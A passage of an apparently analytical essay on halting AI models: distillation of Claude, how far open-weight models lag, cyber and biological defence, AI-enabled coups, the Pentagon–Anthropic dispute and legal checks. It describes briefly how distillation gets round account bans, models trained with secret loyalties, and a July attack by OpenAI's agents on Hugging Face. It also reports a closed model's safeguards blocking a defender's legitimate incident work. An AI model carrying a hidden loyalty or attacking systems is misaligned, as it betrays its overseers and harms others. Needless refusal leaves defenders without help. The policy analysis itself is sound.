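Someone who wants part of a model's ability can also copy it without access to the weights. They send the model a very large number of prompts, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They can also have the original model grade their model's answers and use the grades as rewards in training. The new model learns mostly what the prompts cover, so using only programming prompts makes it better at programming but doesn't produce a full copy of the original.

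In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, although it does not sell access to Claude in China. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter with further accusations that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations it had disrupted since December 2025. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarised the report's claims about distillation.

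| Anthropic's claim | Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | All three together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 | 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
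| September 2026 | Alibaba, one of seven laboratories named | – | 151 million in one operation |

The counts and the judgements about who was responsible are Anthropic's own. It says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The June and September figures for Alibaba may overlap, so adding them could count some activity twice. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting copying, so the rise from 16 million to 151 million does not prove that copying increased tenfold.

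Anthropic also has an interest in how people read these numbers. It supports restrictions on chip sales to China, and some people cite the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as evidence that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic replies that much of this progress came from American models. That could be true, but a count of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them.

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that competitors used fraudulent accounts, broke its terms of service and got round its regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported disagreement about where such conduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's position is awkward because it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data. But the legal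 question hardly affects halting, because a copied ability remains after the original model is withdrawn, whether or not the copying was lawful.

Closing accounts slows this kind of copying but doesn't end it. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

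Withdrawing the model altogether would stop the copying, because distillation requires querying the model. The developer would still have no control over models that others had already trained on its outputs. The owners of those models could switch them off if they had kept them closed, but nobody could do so once the weights were published. Anthropic adds that such models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards.

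Restricting access early is therefore a much better protection against distillation than withdrawing a model later. Lawfare reported the June letter's claim that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber abilities sooner. But the operation ClawBeat describes copied Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, weaker models that Anthropic sold to the public. A few people in a Discord channel might have collected some of Mythos Preview's answers, but tens of millions of exchanges through a contractor's environment would have been much easier to notice.

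### How soon open models catch up

Even without theft or copying, other developers eventually build models with the same capabilities. If they publish the weights, those capabilities become available to everyone, so the usual measure of catch-up is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at four months. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The estimate is the average time between those two dates.

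The estimated lag depends a lot on how Epoch defines "significantly". The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but was still behind Gemini 3 Pro, a model five months older. Under Epoch's rule it had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro too, because the margin of error is larger than the difference between their scores. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

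Epoch thinks even its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, and the index leaves out models that outsiders can't test.

The lag in cyber ability has been somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a data analyst with little security knowledge to work for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before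 it.

In the other kind of test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

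From the two tests together, AISI estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this estimate does not predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

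Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks. Lyptus also found that the length of task the leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index.

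An attacker who waits for the open model also pays less. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The ability also soon spreads from rented servers to home computers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. Cloud companies and chip inspectors could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability for some months after the first open release, but probably not for years.

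Some catch-up that looks independent may rely on copying. Moonshot and Z.AI, which made several of the strongest open-weight models in these comparisons, are among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude (ClawBeat lists Z.AI as Zhipu). If the accusations are right, the measured lag reflects both their own research and copying, and nobody outside those companies can tell how much each contributed. This matters for halting because a follower that depends on copying will slow down if the leader withdraws the model it copies from, while one that does its own research will catch up on schedule. If followers do depend on copying, a permanent withdrawal might delay catch-up by more than four months.

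### What four months buys

Premise 4 can be true when a developer halts a model but become false within months. Suppose a developer permanently withdraws a closed model as soon as a dangerous ability appears, nobody has stolen the model, and an open-weight equivalent arrives four months later. The ability then stays scarce for about four months. Whether this is enough depends on how long the world needs to protect itself.

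If the necessary defences take *T* months and the lag is *L* months, the public is exposed for *T* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger. Publishing the weights on the first day would have exposed the public for the full *T* months.

| Time needed for defences | Exposure after immediate open release | Exposure after withdrawal, with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None |
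| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 20 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 56 months |

The withdrawal removes the danger if defences take two months, but only a sixth of the exposure if they take two years. Suppose each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of a disaster. Cutting the exposure from 24 months to 20 then lowers the chance of at least one disaster from about 21% to about 18%. A developer might reasonably accept a large commercial loss to prevent disaster in three of every hundred such cases, but disaster would still occur in about 18.

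A developer that takes three months to discover the danger has only one month left of a four-month period of scarcity. Theft can eliminate that period entirely. If there is a one-in-four chance that somebody steals the weights and publishes them immediately, the expected period of scarcity falls from four months to three, although the actual period will be either four months or zero.

Another closed developer may also have an equivalent model long before an open one exists, since American laboratories are often only a few months apart. This is less serious for premise 4 than an open release because the second developer can also apply safeguards and withdraw its model, though someone has to persuade it to do so.

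The calculation also assumes that defenders start work at once and have what they need. If they need the dangerous model itself to find the flaws they have to repair, withdrawing it from everyone wastes the time gained. Keeping access open to an approved list of defenders, as in Project Glasswing, makes better use of that time. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

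### Patching software and preparing for a pandemic

A short delay helps most with software, because a company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An organisation with its own engineers and automatic updates can fix many vulnerabilities in four months.

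Many others cannot. Maintainers of open-source software fixed 14% of the severe flaws in the first six weeks of Glasswing. If they kept fixing 14% of the remainder every six weeks, they would have fixed only about 35% after four months. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic had reported some of those flaws only recently.

A flaw also remains dangerous until users install the fix. Open-source projects usually publish fixes before users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The relevant time is therefore how long it takes attackers' likely targets to install a patch, not how long the best programmer needs to write it. That may be days for a browser that updates itself,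 but years for a hospital that runs old equipment it can't switch off.

Preparing for a biological attack is slower at every stage. Scientists have to identify the pathogen, develop a vaccine or drug and test it on people, then companies have to manufacture it and governments distribute it. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in December. Most of the world waited longer for a dose. At that speed, a four-month lag would still leave seven months of exposure before anyone was vaccinated.

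Moreover, scientists in 2020 knew which virus they were fighting, whereas defenders preparing for an attack do not know which pathogen to expect. They have to rely on general measures such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and systems that detect new diseases early. These would take years to install on a large scale, which fits Amodei's view of biological defence. If one developer withdrew a model that can help design such a virus, this would therefore give little protection unless other developers held back as well. However, a person with the instructions still needs materials and laboratory skill, so the arrival of an equivalent model would not mean an immediate attack.

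### Does leakage make closure pointless?

The estimates of the lag support the claim that bad people will get powerful AI even if developers keep it closed. But it still matters when they get it, how many of them do, and what defenders have done in the meantime. So it doesn't follow that keeping AI closed only keeps it from good people, as some advocates of open weights argue.

The four routes also give very different numbers of people access. A state that steals a model's weights will probably keep them secret, partly to preserve its advantage. A distilled model may stay on its owner's servers. Publication gives the whole model to everyone, including thousands of people who could never have stolen or copied it. A developer can keep a closed model from a teenager with a grudge even if it cannot keep out China's best hackers, and that alone may be reason enough to close it. This helps little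 if the main danger comes from hostile states, because theft by one of them would then defeat the halt almost as completely as publication.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a case for delay that even supporters of open weights might accept. He estimates that open models are about six months behind the leading closed ones and expects the gap to last. If the closed models are well aligned (they reliably do what people want) and open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, help them prepare and plan a response. He expects the defenders to keep their advantage after that. He is therefore less worried than one might expect about open-weight models escaping human control, and he doesn't think campaigners should use their influence to seek a ban on open weights.

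His argument depends on the leaders' models being safe, but he says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models have the same fault as the open ones that follow, six months of help from them might be useless or even harmful. The attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer's models, and Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself.

Alexander's argument about misuse relies more on politics than on the lag. He thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after a small one. He expects criminals to use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to then ban such models long before any attack could bring down the internet. He expects the same with biological weapons, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks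 twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a minor attack to provoke a ban in time.

This plan is weak because a ban cannot recall models people have already downloaded. It could only prevent the release of stronger ones. A ban would therefore have to come while the published models were still fairly weak, and whether there is time for that depends on how fast they improve. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took six months, governments would have four and a half years to notice and act. If each took one month, they would have nine months, and bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no attempted attack in that time. Alexander admits this is the strongest argument against him, but answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking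 would alarm people in any case.

A more direct objection to delay is that it also holds back defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made this argument after the July attack. He said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thought this was overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

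Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, and they would have been worse off without one. The hospital has nobody to use the weights, so it gains little from having them, but it would gain a lot from a few more months for its suppliers to fix their software. The best arrangement for the hospital would give those suppliers the strongest model early and everyone else the same model later. A closed developer can do that for as long as its lead lasts. Biological defence would require a delay of years, which the developer could maintain only if every capable rival stopped too.

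## Who holds the power to halt: concentration of control and possible checks

A closed developer that is ahead of its competitors can decide who gets its strongest model. It can give the model to a hospital's software suppliers before anyone else has it, give it to a business partner, refuse it to a rival's customers, or keep it for itself. The halting argument holds only if this power does less harm than the halts prevent (Premise 5).

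The objection to premise 5 does not assume that developers have bad intentions. An off switch works the same way whether its owner wants to prevent a catastrophe, win a contract dispute or please a president. The owner can call any of these a safety measure, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to contradict it. If one company has a model that nobody can replace, withdrawing it removes the danger completely, but the threat of withdrawal is also effective, because customers will accept almost any terms to keep the model.

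This worry predates current models. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values. The objection to concentrating this power covers four harms, which need different remedies.

| Harm | How it happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | The owner uses access to weaken competitors or dictate terms | OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 (disputed motive) |
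| Arbitrary denial of service | The owner or an official cuts people off without a good reason or a hearing | Foreign users of Fable 5, 2026 (reason never made public in full) |
| Government pressure | Officials lean on a few companies to stop a use, or to permit one | The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Seizure of political power | A small group keeps the strongest AI and uses it against everyone else | None known |

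### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup this way, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

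AI could help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. A leader might replace officials or soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, leaving nobody who would refuse an illegal order. Someone who controls a model's training might give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally while governments and armies adopt it and serves that person later. Or a few people might have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

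Only exclusive access depends directly on keeping a model closed. A president could train an open-weight model to obey him alone and install it throughout the army. Publishing a model's weights would let more people search for a secret loyalty, but auditors could also search for one on the developer's servers.

A halt can also add to the exclusive access that the coup scenario relies on. When a developer withdraws a model from the public on safety grounds but keeps using it internally, the gap between insiders and everyone else widens. Even if the insiders are sincere about the danger, a later chief executive or a government that takes over the project would inherit their advantage.

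Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that do not rely on open weights. They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with multiple stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Their argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to test it on, so it rests on a forecast and on the history of coups.

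### Bostrom on safety and the spread of control

In an analysis of openness published two years before GPT-2, Bostrom weighed the risk of monopoly against the risk of a careless race. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but gave no single verdict for the long term, partly because the answer depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI soon, since many of them would otherwise die before it could help them. But anyone who gives future generations equal weight should accept a long delay in return for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

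The choice between closed and open development can be finely balanced, as some invented figures show. Suppose that closed development brings a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 4% chance of lasting tyranny, while open development brings 7% and 1%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, openness is better, with a total risk of 8% against 9%. If the catastrophe is twice as bad as the tyranny, closure is better, with a weighted total of 14 against 15. Nobody knows the real probabilities to within a few percentage points, so confident claims that one policy is safer overall deserve suspicion.

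Part of Bostrom's answer avoids the trade-off, because he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on either view of whose welfare counts. A closed developer can therefore keep a model private and still publish the conditions under which it would halt that model. Publishing the conditions does not prevent an abusive halt, but it at least lets outsiders see when the developer departs from them.

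### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government accused Anthropic, a closed developer, of seeking the kind of power the objection describes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

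On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The designation is for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

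Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The company received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

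The government had a serious argument. In a brief supporting the Pentagon, the America First Policy Institute argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk for an army even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the public. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon claimed in court in May that Anthropic might cut off its technology at any time because of its "ideological" views. People who fear that a few companies will control AI could make the same complaint, even though many of them would otherwise distrust the Pentagon.

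### A closed model that its developer cannot switch off

Once Anthropic supplies a Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. The installed model does not change by itself, so to change its behaviour Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies would test before adopting. The two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government did not contest any of this before Judge Lin.

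Claude Gov is therefore an exception to premise 1. Anthropic keeps the model closed to the public but has given up the power to withdraw it from the Pentagon. This means Anthropic cannot cut the Pentagon off in the middle of an operation. But if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in the model, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, and the Pentagon would decide whether to stop using the model. The arrangement is still much safer than publishing the weights, because someone can halt every copy. But that power belongs to the model's most powerful user, which may not want to give up the model during a war.

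Anthropic also keeps its influence over later models, since it could refuse to supply the next Claude or train it to refuse more requests. A customer that installs its own copy is protected from a sudden shutdown and loses nothing it already has, but it still depends on Anthropic for improvements.

### Two courts on the designation

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different procurement laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. But she found that officials had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found no evidence that they had considered milder measures, although the law allows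 such a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available.

The other case went straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted.

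Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction matters for any developer with the power to halt a system, because a customer who knows the supplier's limits beforehand can go elsewhere, while a supplier that hides a switch in its product can use it to coerce the customer. Under the majority's reading, suppliers get no credit for disclosing their limits, so they have a commercial reason to build fewer refusals into models they hope to sell to the military.

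The judges also disagreed about how much procedure matters. Lin held that the Pentagon's procedural errors had harmed Anthropic. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought the shortcomings in the case before it were harmless, because hearing Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning would let an official who has already made a decision skip the hearing, even though the hearing might have persuaded him.

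On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

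### Losing access to Fable and to Cursor

The suspension of Fable 5 in June affected foreigners differently from Americans. Foreign users lost the service because of an order from a government they could not vote for, and the first relaxation of that order helped only American organisations. A bank in Frankfurt had no obvious official to petition, and its own government had no authority over Anthropic's servers in the United States.

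A foreign customer can protect itself against a halt by keeping a second supplier from another country or by downloading an open-weight model. Either choice is sensible for the customer but makes future halts less effective, because the customer will switch to the other model when one is ordered. A government that halts models too readily therefore gives customers a reason to avoid the models it can halt.

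OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, is mainly about market power. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date, and would not supply future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also cited a new responsibility to ensure that people used its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, within those terms.

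These reasons may all be sincere. Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, and a company that expects a customer to distil its model has good grounds for refusing to serve it. But xAI was also a direct competitor, and its owner had sued OpenAI and lost in May. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to refuse, so the decision alone cannot show which mattered more.

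The harm to programmers was probably modest. They had 76 days' notice, compared with hours for users of Fable. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Cursor's chief executive, and that Anthropic planned to add computing power for Claude there. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts for some features, though not for autocomplete or background agents. If OpenAI had been the only company with a good coding model, the same decision could have ruined Cursor.

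### When safeguards block a defender

A closed model's safeguards can deny service to a defender without anyone intending it. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, a closed model's safeguards blocked its work on the incident, and it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Analysing an attack with a model requires showing it the attacker's code and asking what the code does. A classifier may be unable to tell this from a request by the attacker, and the defender has nobody to argue with during an emergency.

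Developers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI through Daybreak. But an organisation that has never been attacked may not think to apply, and the developer can reject its application. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no approval and doesn't have to send another company the evidence of an attack, which may include passwords.

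This is a good argument for having some capable open-weight model available, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face even though American government testers judged it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the best closed models. A defender reading logs and an attacker searching for a new flaw may need different levels of ability, so developers might be able to publish models that are good enough for the defender while withholding those that would mainly help the attacker. Where both need the same ability, someone has to decide whether helping defenders matters more than hindering attackers.

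### Does publishing weights distribute control?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) argues that releasing weights does not by itself distribute control over AI, and that there are other ways to distribute it, such as having the public take part in decisions about how companies develop and use the most powerful models.

The cost of computing supports the first part of their argument. Suppose a company and its critics have the same weights and need eight chips to run each copy. A company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while critics with 80 chips can run ten. In a contest that depends on how much work the copies do, such as a search for flaws in each other's systems, having the weights hardly helps the critics. The company also decides what to publish and when, so it can always keep a newer model for itself.

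Advocates of open weights answer that other checks depend on the goodwill of the powerful. A company can ignore its public advisory panel and a government can abolish a regulator, but neither can easily take back a file that millions of people have downloaded. WizardLM-2 remained available for more than two years after Microsoft tried to recall it. Anthropic, by contrast, made its promise to pause in a document that its board can revise at any time, and has since changed that promise.

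This reply is convincing for models that people already have, but less convincing for the next model, because its developer has to choose to publish it, and that choice also depends on goodwill. With open weights, almost nobody can take last year's abilities away from people, which may be enough to keep a business running or a newspaper independent of a censor. Open weights offer much less protection against a group with this year's abilities and far more chips, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear.

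### Do safety arguments serve incumbents?

Critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks say that closed developers use safety arguments to protect their businesses. The suspicion is reasonable, because a ban on open weights would remove these developers' cheapest competitors. Safety rules can also favour large companies unintentionally. If every developer had to spend $5 million on testing, that would add 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

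Anthropic replied that it sought no ban and wanted its own models to face the same mandatory tests. That answers the crudest version of the charge, but a rich company can still meet a common standard more easily than a poorer one, although a law can exempt models below a certain cost or ability. Whatever their merits for safety, Amodei's proposals to limit distillation and chip exports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

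Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence that its stated principles are more than advertising. The company had a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, knew what it was risking, and could have kept the contract by deleting two clauses. A cynic could reply that the refusal also won it admiration among customers and recruits. Either way, refusing to help with autonomous weapons is little evidence that Anthropic is right or wrong about open weights.

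An argument can serve the interests of the person making it and still be true. Makers of cheap open models also have an interest in believing that openness is safe, and so do the companies that sell chips to run them. Regulators should therefore judge a proposed rule by the evidence of danger, whether it binds the company that proposed it, and whether a smaller competitor could comply.

### Laws that allow or require a halt

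The order that stopped Fable 5 relied on export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act contains a power designed for recalling AI models from the public. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and it can make those commitments binding. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

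A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also has procedural rights and can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. European officials therefore have a clearer way to order a halt than the American government had in June, and providers have a clearer way to contest it. The Commission could also order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model in Europe, but to halt its use, it would have to pursue everyone who kept a copy.

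In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of any model that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed this ability, and a written account of when they would use it, before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted the next year, does not require a shutdown capability.

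SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered the model's training and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. Earlier drafts had alarmed open-source developers, who feared liability for copies on other people's computers. Limiting the definition to what the developer controlled met that objection, but it also meant that a company could publish a model, shut down its own servers and comply fully while everyone else's copies kept running. The bill would thus have made premise 1 a legal duty for closed models but would not have addressed premise 4.

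Even this limited duty might have been useful inside companies. OpenAI took nine days in July 2026 to find every running version of the prototype that had attacked Hugging Face. A developer legally required to be able to stop a model promptly would have had a reason to build the necessary tools before an incident. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, a consideration not visible in the order against Fable.

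### Comparing the checks

Several checks could make it safer to leave the power to halt with a company or an official. They protect against different abuses, and some make a justified halt harder.

| Check | Abuse it limits best | Main weakness | Effect on an urgent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Arbitrary denial | The owner may be able to rewrite them | None, if they provide for emergencies |
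| A statutory process with appeal | Government pressure | Courts are slow and may defer to officials | None, if the hearing comes afterwards |
| Several independent providers | Market power | One government may be able to order all of them | Every provider has to stop |
| Outside evaluators | False claims of danger | They cannot compel anyone to stop or resume | Little, if they already have access |
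| Continuity for critical users | Abrupt loss of a vital service | It may keep a dangerous model running | Some copies stay on |

Having several providers protects customers most directly, but it also weakens the ability to halt the most. Suppose that each provider independently has a 10% chance of cutting a customer off unfairly and an 80% chance of withdrawing a model that really is dangerous. With three equivalent providers instead of one, the chance that the customer unfairly loses all access falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the chance that every provider withdraws models that share a danger falls from 80% to about 51%. A legal order to all three would restore the halt, but the power to issue such orders would also let the government cut the customer off. So a society with many providers needs better legal checks on officials than one that relies on the companies to restrain one another.

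An appeal protects against a bad order only if the court rules in time. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the law behind the D.C. Circuit case lets an excluded company petition for review within 60 days. Anthropic filed within five days of receiving notice. The D.C. Circuit's judgment came 205 days after the notice, and Judge Lin's came after 176. Epoch estimates that open models catch up with the best closed ones in about four months, so a developer that wins after six months may regain the right to sell a model that open models have already matched.

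A law could deal with both urgency and delay by making emergency halts expire. An official could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless an independent body had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. The Fable order of 12 June would have reached that point on 26 June, five days before the model returned. This rule would limit a mistaken or malicious order to two weeks but let a halt on a dangerous model continue for as long as the evidence supported it. The reviewers would need access to secret evidence and experts who could judge it, and officials would have to be barred from reissuing a lapsed order on the same grounds.

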